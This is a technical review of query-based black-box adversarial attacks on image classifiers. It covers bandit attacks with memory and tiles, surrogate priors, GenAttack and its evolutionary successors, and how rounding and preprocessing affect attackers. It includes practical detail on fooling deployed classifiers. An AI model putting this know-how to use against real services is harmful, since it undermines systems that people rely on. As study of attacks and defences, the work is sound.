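One can read p as the attacker's confidence that raising the pixel value will raise the loss. It starts at 0.5, and each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(2ηΔ). After any number of rounds, therefore,

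v = tanh(η × the sum of all Δ so far)

The exponentiated rule keeps the same running sum as the additive rule but uses tanh to map it to values between −1 and 1. The ℓ∞ image step uses only the signs of v, which tanh preserves, so both rules would move the image in the same way given the same measurements. The next probes would differ, because the exponentiated rule's bounded v keeps x + rv close to the image.

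### The three-pixel image with and without memory

The following run uses the three-pixel image with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an image step of 0.05, η = 0.5 and probes small enough to measure the slopes accurately. The running sum is η times the sum of all Δ, before tanh is applied. The last column gives the margin for an attacker who uses the same directions but discards each estimate after one step.

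| Round | Direction u | Slope along u | Running sum | New image | Margin | Margin without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.319 | (−0.16, −0.16, −0.16) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.777 | (−0.55, 0.23, −0.55) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.40) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.122 | (−0.61, 0.17, −0.49) | (0.40, 0.55, 0.40) | 0 | 0.125 |
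| 4 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.625 | (−0.92, 0.48, −0.17) | (0.40, 0.60, 0.40) | −0.05 | 0.10 |

The first direction has the same sign for every pixel, so the first estimate does too, and it is wrong for the second pixel. Adding the second estimate corrects that sign. The third estimate has the wrong sign for two pixels, but the slope along that direction is shallow, so the running sum hardly changes and its signs stay correct. The label flips in the fourth round. Without the running sum, the attacker follows the third estimate and still has a correctly labelled image after eight queries.

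In the bandit attack, the running sum holds almost everything the attacker knows about the gradient, because each round measures only one direction. On an Inception v3 image without tiles, the estimate from one round has a cosine of only about 0.002 with the gradient. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 also keeps a running sum, but it adds exact gradients and uses the sum only to make the image transfer better.

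MI-FGSM scales every gradient to the same size, whereas the bandit attack gives more weight to directions with steep slopes, which limited the damage in the third round. The bandit attack's additive rule has no decay factor, so old measurements keep their full weight even after the image and its gradient have changed.

### Results on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception v3 using 10,000 random ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. They tuned each attack, including NES, by grid search. The query counts below are averages over the images on which NES succeeded.

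| Attack | Failures, ℓ∞ | Queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 | Queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits-T | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits-TD | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

NES failed 4.8 times as often as Bandits-TD under the ℓ∞ budget and 2.2 times as often under the ℓ2 budget, and it used 2.5 and 2.9 times as many queries, respectively. The paper's discussion overstates three of these four ratios, giving six and three for failures and five for queries under ℓ2. The abstract claims two to five times fewer failures, which fits the table, and two to four times fewer queries, of which the upper figure is too high.

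Memory alone nearly halved the failures under the ℓ∞ budget but made little difference under ℓ2. Adding tiles cut the remaining failures by about 60% under ℓ∞ and 49% under ℓ2. Under ℓ2, adding tiles also saved far more queries than adding memory did. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of tiles, because it did not test them without memory.

Bandits-T averaged slightly more queries than NES under ℓ∞, at 1,781 across all its successes, which included harder images. If it succeeded on every image that NES did, it must have averaged about 5,900 queries on its other successes.

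### Tuning, and the exception on VGG16

The bandit attack has more settings than NES, and their best values depend strongly on the norm.

| Setting of Bandits-TD | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η for the memory | 100 | 0.1 |
| Image step h | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Exploration δ | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Probe scale r | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Tile width | 6 pixels | 6 pixels |

A learning rate of 100 makes only small changes to v because it multiplies small numbers. With 7,500 unknowns, a typical entry of u is about 0.01, and the slope along u is about a hundredth of the gradient's length. If the gradient has length 1, each round changes a typical entry of v by about 0.03.

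For NES, Ilyas and colleagues set only the number of queries per step and the step size. Under ℓ∞ they used 100 queries and an image step of 0.01, the same step as in the bandit attack. Within the limit of 10,000 queries, NES can move the image 100 times, while the bandit attack, which uses two queries per round, can move it 5,000 times. If each pixel may change by at most 0.05, a pixel can reach that limit after five rounds of the bandit attack, when v is still mostly noise, and the later rounds mainly reverse changes that have the wrong sign.

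Ilyas and colleagues tuned the settings for Inception v3 and used them unchanged on ResNet-50 and the older, simpler VGG16. The released code, *blackbox bandits* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018), also lets users attack both networks with the same settings.

| Target and budget | NES failures | Bandits-TD failures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| VGG16, ℓ∞ | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 10.1% | 9.7% |
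| VGG16, ℓ2 | 11.6% | 17.2% |

On VGG16 under ℓ2, the bandit attack failed about one and a half times as often as NES, which contradicts the paper's statement that its best method consistently outperforms NES. On images that NES solved, Bandits-TD averaged 1,219 queries, almost as many as NES's 1,244.

The figure of 1,219 makes sense if each failed run counts as 10,000 queries. It cannot be an average over successful runs alone, because Bandits-TD averaged only 594 queries over all its successes, and NES also solved most of those images. If failures were counted this way, the bandit attack was usually much faster than NES on VGG16 but failed on about one in fifteen of the images that NES solved.

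Poor tuning may explain part of this, although Ilyas and colleagues did not retune NES for VGG16 either. Cheng, Dong and colleagues also found that Bandits-TD failed more often than NES on VGG-16 under ℓ2 in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), so the exception is probably not an accident of one experiment. A coarse grid might also contribute, since it prevents the attacker from making changes finer than a tile, but neither study isolates the cause.

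### Measuring how good the memory is

The bandit attack moves along its memory without checking whether the memory still points along the gradient. History-PRGF, which Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, analysed, includes that check. In each step, the attacker measures the slope along the previous estimate and along q new random directions, all perpendicular to one another. Multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results gives the new estimate. Its expected squared cosine with the gradient is

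D + (q/(d − 1)) · (1 − D)

where D is the squared cosine between the previous estimate and the new gradient. The result never falls below q/d, the value for q random directions alone. A useless memory therefore costs one query and does no other harm.

A good old estimate contributes far more than the new random directions. Suppose the old estimate still has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient of an Inception v3 image, and the attacker adds 20 random directions. The cosine rises to 0.1004. Without the old estimate, it would be 0.0086. The new directions improve the estimate only slightly at each step, but the improvements add up.

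The accuracy of the old estimate after a step depends on the step size. For a smooth function, Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove that after a step s times the optimal size, the previous estimate keeps at least (1 − s)² of its squared cosine. At a tenth of the optimal size, it keeps at least 81%. Over many steps of that size, the squared cosine settles at about 5.3 times q/d, the same factor as in the calculation for successive gradients with a cosine of 0.9. At the optimal size, the guarantee is zero, because the step may make all the progress available in its direction, leaving the next gradient perpendicular to it.

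With small steps, the attacker moves less far each time but in a more accurate direction. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that, for smooth convex functions, these two effects nearly cancel over a wide range of step sizes. A network's loss does not meet this assumption, so they also ran targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images. For an attack with random directions and no memory, halving the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the median number of queries from 777 to 1,596. For History-PRGF, the median rose only from 484 to 572. For an attacker who cannot tune the step size for each target, memory therefore reduces both the number of queries and the extra queries caused by a poor step size.

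### Priors from surrogate models

An attacker who holds a surrogate can use its gradient as a prior for the target's. Cheng, Dong and colleagues do this in P-RGF, which tilts the random probes towards the surrogate's gradient. If s is that gradient scaled to length 1, each probe has the form

u = √λ · s + √(1 − λ) · ξ

where ξ is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to s, and λ sets how much the attacker relies on the surrogate. The best λ depends on α, the cosine between the two models' gradients. The attacker can estimate α from the slope along s and an estimate of the length of the target's gradient. For the length, Cheng, Dong and colleagues spend ten random probes once every ten steps.

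The formula for λ shows that a surrogate gradient can be useful even when it is only weakly aligned with the true one. On Inception v3 with 50 probes per step, the attacker should ignore the surrogate if α is below about 0.002 and combine its gradient with the probes if α is between about 0.002 and 0.019. Above about 0.019, the best λ is 1, so the attacker should follow the surrogate's gradient and send no probes in that step. A surrogate gradient at an angle of 88.9 degrees to the true one is therefore more useful than 50 random probes.

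Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested P-RGF in untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. They also added Ilyas and colleagues' tiles, again on a 50 by 50 grid. The table shows the average number of queries over successful attacks. All success rates were between 97.7% and 100%, so the averages cover nearly the same images.

| Target | Random directions | With tiles | With surrogate | With both |
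|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 910 | 745 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 372 | 331 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 429 | 265 | 232 |

None of these attacks carries estimates from one step to the next, so the tiles column shows the effect of tiles alone, which the bandit paper did not test. Tiles saved between 30% and 50% of the queries. The surrogate saved more, especially on ResNet-50, whose design is closest to the surrogate's. The two priors overlap, so tiles save only another 12% to 24% once the attacker has the surrogate.

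The surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start of an attack and became less useful as the attack changed the image. Cheng, Dong and colleagues therefore recompute λ during the attack. With λ fixed at 0.5, P-RGF needed 1,119 queries on Inception v3 instead of 745, and its success rate fell below that of an attack using plain random directions.

Later attacks learn more from the surrogate than a single gradient. CG-Attack learns a probability distribution over adversarial perturbations for a given image. The attacker then keeps some of the learned parameters and updates the rest by querying the target, according to the review in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026). The same review describes DifAttack, which trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that fool a classifier from those that determine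 how the image looks. The attacker then searches only over the features that fool the classifier.

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues found that the best score-based attacks combined queries with a surrogate model. MCG came first, with PRGF close behind. SignHunter did best among attacks that estimate the gradient without a surrogate. But attacks with surrogates assume more access than the bandit attack does, and their advantage depends on having a surrogate that resembles the target or the data to train one.

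A learned prior can also hinder the attacker. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to keep adversarial images realistic. In a toy test on 100 samples, a search guided by NES estimates fooled the target in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. An attack that followed a surrogate's gradient instead succeeded in 29% of runs, and ATG, the best of the four attacks tested, succeeded in all of them. The bandit attack's priors carry less risk of this problem because they describe the gradient, not typical images of the original class.

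## GenAttack: evolving a perturbation without gradients

GenAttack uses the same kind of scores as NES and the bandit attack but doesn't estimate gradients from them. It keeps a small population of altered images, compares how close each one comes to the label the attacker wants, and builds new images from parts of the better ones. This makes it a genetic algorithm, a type of method modelled on natural selection. Alzantot and colleagues designed it for targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation.

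### One generation

The attacker makes N copies of the original image and adds to every pixel value an independent random number between −ε and ε. Each generation then has seven steps:

1. Query the model on every member of the population and compute its fitness.
2. Find the elite, the member with the highest fitness, and stop if the model gives it the target label t.
3. Copy the elite unchanged into the next generation.
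4. For each of the N − 1 remaining places, draw two parents at random, with a preference for fitter members.
5. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
6. With probability ρ for each pixel value of the child, add a random number between −αε and αε (mutation).
7. Clip every value to within ε of the original.

The fitness of an image x compares the target's probability pₜ with the combined probability of all other classes:

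F(x) = log pₜ − log Σ p_c, summed over every class c except t

Alzantot and colleagues chose F over the target's probability, pₜ, alone because they found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other probabilities as well. But all the probabilities add up to 1, so the others always sum to 1 − pₜ, and F is the logarithm of the target's odds, pₜ/(1 − pₜ). F therefore ranks any two images in the same order as pₜ does, and an attacker could compute it from pₜ alone.

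The logarithm matters because of how GenAttack selects parents. It applies a softmax, which gives member i the selection probability

wᵢ = e^(Fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(Fⱼ/τ)

where τ is a temperature. The lower it is, the more strongly selection favours the fittest members. Suppose two images give the target probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003, which are typical sizes early in an attack on a model with 1,000 classes. At τ = 0.3, the second image is about 39 times as likely to become a parent as the first. With raw probabilities in place of F, it would be less than 1% more likely, and selection would be almost random.

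Copying the elite ensures that the best fitness never falls from one generation to the next. It also removes the need for one query per generation, because the attacker already knows the elite's score. A run of G generations therefore needs G(N − 1) + 1 queries, and the code released by Alzantot and colleagues counts them this way. But the code evaluates the elite again in each generation, so with a population of six it runs the model about 20% more often than it reports.

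### Crossover on the three-pixel image

The three-pixel classifier has two classes, so the target can only be the one wrong label, and the fitness equals the negative of the margin. Take an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and two parents:

| Image | Change to the original | Margin | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | (−0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Parent B | (0.05, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Child | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | 0.05 |

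Parent A lowers the first pixel, which helps the attack, but also lowers the second, which hurts it. Parent B gets the first pixel wrong and the second right. The child takes the first pixel from A and the other two from B, and this combination changes the classifier's label.

This child is the only one with a negative margin among the eight images the two parents can produce, which include copies of themselves and have margins from −0.05 to 0.50. If each pixel is equally likely to come from either parent, five children have a 49% chance of including it. The average margin of the eight is 0.225, exactly halfway between the parents' margins. This always holds on a linear classifier, because each pixel contributes to the margin separately. Crossover alone therefore brings no progress on average, but it produces varied images, and the attack advances by keeping the best of them.

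GenAttack is slow on large images because it has to accumulate many small gains. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget and the gradient's entries roughly follow a normal distribution, a random starting image for Inception v3 typically changes the loss by about 0.14% as much as a full step along the gradient's signs would, and the change is as likely to hurt the attack as to help it.

### The printed crossover formula

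In their paper, Alzantot and colleagues give the probability that a child takes a pixel value from parent 1 as

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

This formula favours the fitter parent only if both fitness values are positive. Fitness is positive only when the target's probability exceeds one half, and by then the attack is over because the model already gives the image the target label. Both values are therefore negative throughout the search, and the formula favours the worse parent. With fitness values of −2 and −6 (target probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.002), the better parent would supply only −2/−8, or 25%, of the pixels.

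The code that Alzantot and colleagues released does something else. It weights the two parents by their selection probabilities, so that

p = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(F₁ − F₂)/τ))

With the same two parents, the better one supplies 98% of the pixels at τ = 1. At the code's default of τ = 0.3, it supplies all but about two pixels in a million. If the published results came from this code, the error in the formula does not affect them, but anyone who implements GenAttack from the paper will build a different algorithm.

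The weighting also limits how much crossover can do. Suppose the elite's fitness is 1 higher than that of five equally fit rivals. At τ = 0.3, each draw picks the elite 85% of the time, so about 72% of the children have it as both parents. For those children, crossover just copies the elite, and only mutation changes it. As the elite's lead grows, GenAttack becomes more like a random search that tries five small changes to its best image and keeps any improvement. Crossover mixes the population properly only when the fitness values lie within a fraction of τ of one another. Alzantot and colleagues tested different population sizes and mutation rates but did not test the attack without crossover, so crossover's contribution is unknown.

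The code differs from the published algorithm in two further ways. It perturbs only a fraction of the values in the starting images, equal to the mutation rate, instead of all of them. It also clips the image it sends to the model but not the stored perturbation, so the stored perturbation can exceed the budget. Once a stored value is well outside the budget, small mutations to it no longer change the image.

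### Six members, coarse noise and fading mutations

Genetic algorithms usually need large populations to search spaces with many dimensions, but each new member requires a query. Alzantot and colleagues tested several population sizes on 20 images, measuring the average numbers of generations and queries until success. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total, so the researchers chose six as a compromise. Twenty images is a small test for such an influential setting, and the example commands published with their code use a population of four for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

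GenAttack adds two refinements for ImageNet. The first is to evolve a perturbation of 96 × 96 pixels and enlarge it to 299 × 299 by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values. This reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 27,648. Like the bandit attack's tiles, it exploits the similarity between neighbouring pixels, but on a finer grid. In the linear estimate above, a random perturbation then achieves about 0.43% of the best possible change within the smaller space, three times the share at full resolution.

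The other refinement reduces the mutation settings when the search stalls:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ)

Here n is the number of plateaus so far, where a plateau is 100 consecutive generations without an improvement in the best fitness. Before the first plateau, mutation adds noise of up to 40% of the budget to about half of each child's values. The range α reaches its minimum after 10 plateaus and the rate ρ after 16. This schedule is meant to explore widely at first and then make finer changes near a solution. In a comparison, it needed fewer queries to succeed than fixed mutation rates did.

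The released code waits longer before reducing the settings. While the gap between the target's probability and the highest probability is 0.40 or more, it waits for 300 generations without improvement instead of 100. Each such plateau takes 1,500 queries, so an attack that succeeds after 11,000 queries can include at most seven.

### Targeted results

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, which estimates slopes for a few pixel values at a time. They attacked correctly labelled test images, with a random target class for each. The medians cover only successful attacks, and the query caps apply to GenAttack.

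| Model and ℓ∞ budget | Images | Query cap | GenAttack success | Median queries | ZOO success | ZOO median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| Inception v3, 0.05 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| Inception v3, 0.05, without the two refinements | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 97,493 | not tested | not tested |

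Leaving out failures hardly affects GenAttack's median query counts. On CIFAR-10 it failed on 35 of 1,000 images, and counting those as the attacks needing the most queries would move the median only from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of the successes. The omission matters much more for ZOO on Inception v3, where its median covers only the 18 images on which it succeeded, probably among the easiest, while GenAttack's covers all 100. ZOO's median is about 236 times GenAttack's, and this ratio therefore understates GenAttack's advantage on this task.

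However, the two attacks had slightly different goals. ZOO looks for a small Euclidean change and has no fixed ℓ∞ limit. Alzantot and colleagues set GenAttack's ℓ∞ budget to the average of the largest pixel changes in ZOO's successful images, so some of those images must exceed it. GenAttack's success rate on Inception v3 also comes from only 100 images. If it failed on 3% of all images, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 100.

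The two refinements together cut the median by a factor of 8.8. Alzantot and colleagues also published an example in which they attacked an image of a squirrel to make the model label it a parking meter. The attack took 74,171 queries without the refinements and 11,696 with them. Neither comparison separates the effect of coarser noise from that of the mutation schedule, and some of the improvement may come simply from larger mutations. In the example commands, the version without refinements mutates 0.5% of the values by up to 15% of the budget. The refined version mutates every value in the first ten generations and about half of the values after that, by up to 40% of the budget. From the eleventh generation until the first plateau, its typical mutation, measured as a root mean square over all values, is about 27 times larger than without the refinements, and in the first ten generations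 it is larger still.

GenAttack's advantage over NES is much less certain. Alzantot and colleagues report that NES needs a median of 14,737 queries on Inception v3 at the same ℓ∞ budget, 33% more than GenAttack. But Ilyas and colleagues measured a median of only 11,550 for NES. GenAttack needs just 4% fewer queries than that, a gap that a different choice of images could easily produce.

Without its refinements, GenAttack needed six to nine times as many queries as NES, which also ran at full resolution. The ratio depends on which of the two NES figures is used. This suggests that estimating a gradient makes better use of each query than evolving a population, and that GenAttack caught up by searching a smaller space with better-chosen steps. NES could also search a smaller space, for instance by using the bandit attack's tiles.

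A third method in the comparison, AutoZOOM, improves on ZOO by estimating slopes in a compressed space. It needed 13,099 queries, but it changed some pixel values by up to 0.75, fifteen times GenAttack's limit, so the two query counts are weak evidence of which search is better.

### Better starting points and mutations

*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019), an early successor, includes the size of the perturbation in the fitness. It rewards images that both mislead the model and stay close to the original, whereas GenAttack treats every change within the budget as equally good. It also varies the strength of the starting noise and the number and size of the noise points, so that the first generation is more diverse.

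Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, changed nearly every step of the genetic algorithm. Their QuEry Attack is untargeted and minimises a fitness made up of the margin plus a penalty on Euclidean distance. In GenAttack, the chance of becoming a parent depends on the size of the fitness values, a method they say has fallen out of favour because of known problems. QuEry Attack instead uses tournaments, picking a few members at random and making the best of them a parent, so only their ranking matters and there is no temperature to set.

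QuEry Attack takes its starting images and mutations from Square Attack, the random search included in AutoAttack. Each starting image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of a stripe shifted by +ε or −ε, and each mutation changes a square patch. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. QuEry Attack differs from Square Attack mainly in having a population and crossover, so comparing the two gives some idea of what evolution adds.

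Lapid and colleagues ran both on 200 ImageNet images per network. With a budget of 6/255, the results were close:

| Network | QuEry Attack success | Median queries | Square Attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |

At 24/255, QuEry Attack needed a median of one query on all three networks, compared with five for Square Attack. So for at least half of the images, the first striped image fooled the network before any selection, crossover or mutation. On CIFAR-10 at 6/255, QuEry Attack succeeded more often than Square Attack on ResNet-50 (99% against 87%) but less often on Inception v3 (91% against 95.5%). The evolutionary part of the attack may help on some networks, but most of the attack's success appears to come from its starting patterns.

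### Adding gradient estimates to the population

Agarwal and Pope combined genetic search with gradient estimation in *GenGradAttack* (2024). Their attack follows GenAttack up to crossover, then estimates a gradient for each child with two-sided finite differences and moves the child along it before mutation. On MNIST it succeeded on 95.06% of images with a median of 556 queries, compared with 996 for GenAttack. On Inception v3 it succeeded on every image with a median of 7,254 queries, compared with 11,201 in their own run of GenAttack.

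These query counts are hard to reconcile with the method. A two-sided estimate of the full gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST image and 536,406 for an Inception v3 image, many times the reported totals, and the algorithm requires one estimate per child. One MNIST attack succeeded after 26 queries. Either the attack estimates far less than a full gradient, which Agarwal and Pope do not describe, or the counts leave out the queries used for finite differences. An ImageNet attack that they count as 96 queries ran for 367 seconds, almost four seconds per query. Either uncounted evaluations or slow hardware would explain that time.

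The pseudocode also discards each refinement, because after refining a child it mutates the unrefined version and stores the result. The baseline is uncertain too, because the abstract gives GenAttack's MNIST success rate as 100% but the results table gives 94.25%. The claimed halving of queries on MNIST therefore needs an independent test that counts every model evaluation.

In Agarwal and Pope's examples, the number of queries varied widely with the target class. Getting a handwritten 2 classified as a 3 took 26 queries, while getting a 3 classified as a 7 took 42,956. On ImageNet, the attack needed 96 queries to get a German shepherd classified as a miniature pinscher and 5,986 to get a junco, a small bird, classified as a home theatre. With this much variation, the median over random targets is a poor guide to how many queries a particular attack will take. Agarwal and Pope also found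 that a fixed mutation rate worked best, contrary to GenAttack's result, so the value of the decaying schedule may depend on the rest of the algorithm.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) links populations to gradients more carefully. In consensus-based optimisation (CBO), a population of images drifts towards its own weighted average while random noise keeps it spread out. The weights grow exponentially with fitness, as in GenAttack's softmax. A simpler variant, consensus hopping, draws a new population around the weighted average at each step. The paper proves that, for an infinitely large population and small noise, one such step is approximately a step along the gradient. In practice, consensus hopping and NES needed almost the same number of queries.

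The proof suggests why a method that never computes a gradient can still make steady progress, although it does not cover GenAttack. If crossover took pixels equally from both parents, the average child before mutation would be exactly this kind of weighted average of the population, so GenAttack's children would on average shift roughly along the gradient. With only six members in the population, any one generation can differ greatly from that average.

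The same study compared population methods in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. All three methods succeeded on every image, with median query counts of 310 for CBO, 645 for diagonal CMA, and 1,786 for NES. Diagonal CMA is an evolution strategy that learns how widely to vary each pixel value. When the researchers let CMA's stored perturbations exceed the budget and clipped only the images sent to the model, as GenAttack's code does, CMA's median rose to 729. They attribute the increase to flat regions where different perturbations produce the same image and therefore the same loss.

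In untargeted attacks with coarse noise on 10,000 ImageNet images, CBO needed a median of 120 queries on Inception v3, compared with 1,072 for NES. But the researchers call its performance unsatisfactory in the harder targeted attacks on ImageNet, the setting for GenAttack's strongest claim.

Other work uses evolution only to find a starting point. In an ImageNet experiment in *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025), the evolutionary method CMA made fast progress at first but did not reach a satisfactory adversarial image on its own. A method that learns the gradient from queries then completed the attack, starting from CMA's result.

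### Evolving generated images

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, generate new images instead of altering existing ones. They evolve the list of random numbers that a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns into a realistic image of a requested class. The list has 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 pictures, far fewer than the images' 784 and 3,072 pixel values. The fitness function rewards images for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain. The more successful of two versions also rewards a low probability for the requested class.

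Nesmachnow and Toutouh report success rates of up to 35% for digits and 75% for CIFAR-10. For the digits, the rate is the share of 1.5 million generated images that counted as attacks. The method has no original image to perturb and no perturbation budget, so these rates cannot be compared with GenAttack's. It also relies on the GAN producing an image of the requested class. If a generated "4" also looks like a 9 to a person, classifying it as a 9 is not a mistake.

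### Which search method works best

Most of these papers change the starting images, the fitness or the resolution along with the search method. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared seven search methods on the same task: a plain genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and two newer methods. Differential evolution creates new candidates by adding the difference between two members of the population to a third. All seven attacks were untargeted, worked on every pixel at full resolution, and used a population of 500 for up to 500 generations with a software library's default settings.

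The genetic algorithm and SHADE, a version of differential evolution that adapts its own settings, did best overall. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and a light penalty on the size of the change, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97.4% of images and SHADE on 89.6%, while the other five methods ranged from 53.3% to 81.8%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 90%. Judging by the percentages, the samples were probably only 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images, so small differences between methods mean little. Nobody tuned the methods, and tuning could also change the order.

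Without the size penalty, nearly every successful attack succeeded in the first generation, which consists of random noise, so the search contributed almost nothing. A light penalty raised the genetic algorithm's success on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1 from 24.7% to 61.0%. Zarzecki and Arabas explain that the penalty draws the population towards perturbations that are both effective and small. The result is still puzzling, because a penalty on size does not help the attack cross a decision boundary. The search may have failed without it for some other reason.

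Zarzecki and Arabas argue that attacks need global search methods because the problem has many local optima. Their evidence is that a greedy local search found different perturbations from different random seeds. The search changes one random pixel value at a time until the label flips, then shrinks the changes one by one. It would end in different places even on a linear classifier, where many combinations of pixels can reduce the margin by the same amount. Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs are better evidence of many maxima, but those maxima had nearly equal losses, so an attacker who only needs a wrong label may gain little from exploring several at once.

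The kind of change an attack tries seems to matter more. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.1, Zarzecki and Arabas's genetic algorithm started from random noise and needed an average of roughly 2,000 queries to succeed, assuming their reported average of 4.5 refers to generations. At the slightly smaller budget of 24/255, QuEry Attack's striped images fooled most networks on the first try. The networks and images differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. When Zarzecki and Arabas reduced the budget to 0.01, about 2.5/255, all seven methods failed on every ImageNet image, even with up to 250,000 queries per run.

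## What happens when the attacker has less access than the attack assumes

Deployed systems often give an attacker less information about the model than the original experiments did. How much this weakens an attack depends on which information it uses.

| Attack | Reads from the target | Needs from elsewhere | Preprocessing and input size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Weights | Nothing | Every operation between the submitted image and the network, because the gradient has to pass back through it |
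| MI-FGSM on a surrogate | Nothing | The surrogate's weights, or suitable data to train one | The surrogate's in full, and ideally the target's too |
| Bandit attack | The loss or the correct label's probability, plus the top label to know when to stop | Nothing | The image size and file format that the interface accepts |
| GenAttack | The target class's probability, plus the top label to know when to stop | Nothing | The image size and file format that the interface accepts |

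A deployed classifier rarely receives the image as the attacker made it, because the image is usually preprocessed first. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a chain of sensor, filter and classifier, and argues that a realistic attacker can change only the input to the filter. If the target halves the resolution by averaging blocks of four pixels, a perturbation that raises two pixels in every block and lowers the other two by the same amount disappears. PGD can account for the preprocessing if the attacker knows about it. The two query attacks account for it automatically, because the scores they use come from the whole chain.

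If an attacker has to upload image files, the probes may be too small to survive rounding. NES with Ilyas and colleagues' setting of σ = 0.001 typically changes a pixel value by about a quarter of 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. If the original is an 8-bit image and the attacker saves the first probe in the same format, about 95% of its values round back to the original ones. For the bandit attack's published ℓ∞ settings, the figure is about 91%. Experiments on a local model avoid this because the software passes unrounded numbers to the network. An attacker who uploads files needs larger probes, which make the gradient estimate less accurate because the loss is curved.

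### Rounded scores

As the three-pixel example showed, rounding distorts a finite difference more when the probe is smaller. If a service rounds every probability to a multiple of q, a two-sided difference with probe size δ is off by up to q/(2δ). Averaging over many probes reduces this error only if the scores change enough to round to different multiples.

If the classifier rounds its scores, probes are most likely to return identical scores at the start of an attack. At three decimals, a correct label at 0.9998 shows as 1.000 and a target class at 0.0001 shows as 0.000, and small probes leave both rounded scores unchanged. The bandit attack's running gradient estimate would then stay at zero, and the attack would never change the image.

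GenAttack is less sensitive to rounding than attacks that estimate gradients, because it compares images instead. Its mutations are also much larger than NES probes, so the scores differ more. Rounding a probability can't reverse the order of two images, but it can produce ties and distort the selection of parents. At a temperature of 0.3, an image with a target probability of 0.0014 is about 17 times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.0006, but this preference disappears when both round to 0.001. Images at 0.0014 and 0.0016 round to 0.001 and 0.002, which turns a preference of 1.6 to 1 into one of 10 to 1. If every image's target probability rounds to zero, the logarithm in the fitness is undefined. Adding a small constant fixes that, but the search still has no signal to follow until a mutation lifts an image above 0.0005.

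Rounding can also make attacks that use a margin rank two images in the wrong order. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a common random search that keeps a change if it lowers the gap between the two largest probabilities. For example, an image with top probabilities of 0.454 and 0.346 has a gap of 0.108, and one with 0.456 and 0.354 has a smaller gap of 0.102. When the probabilities are rounded to two decimals, the gaps become 0.10 and 0.11, so the search wrongly prefers the first image.

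A service can also change its scores on purpose. Javeri and colleagues propose returning probabilities that keep the same top label and stay close to the true probabilities, but whose slopes point the attacker in the wrong direction. The method uses no randomness, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the results. It does not affect attacks that read only labels, because it leaves the labels unchanged.

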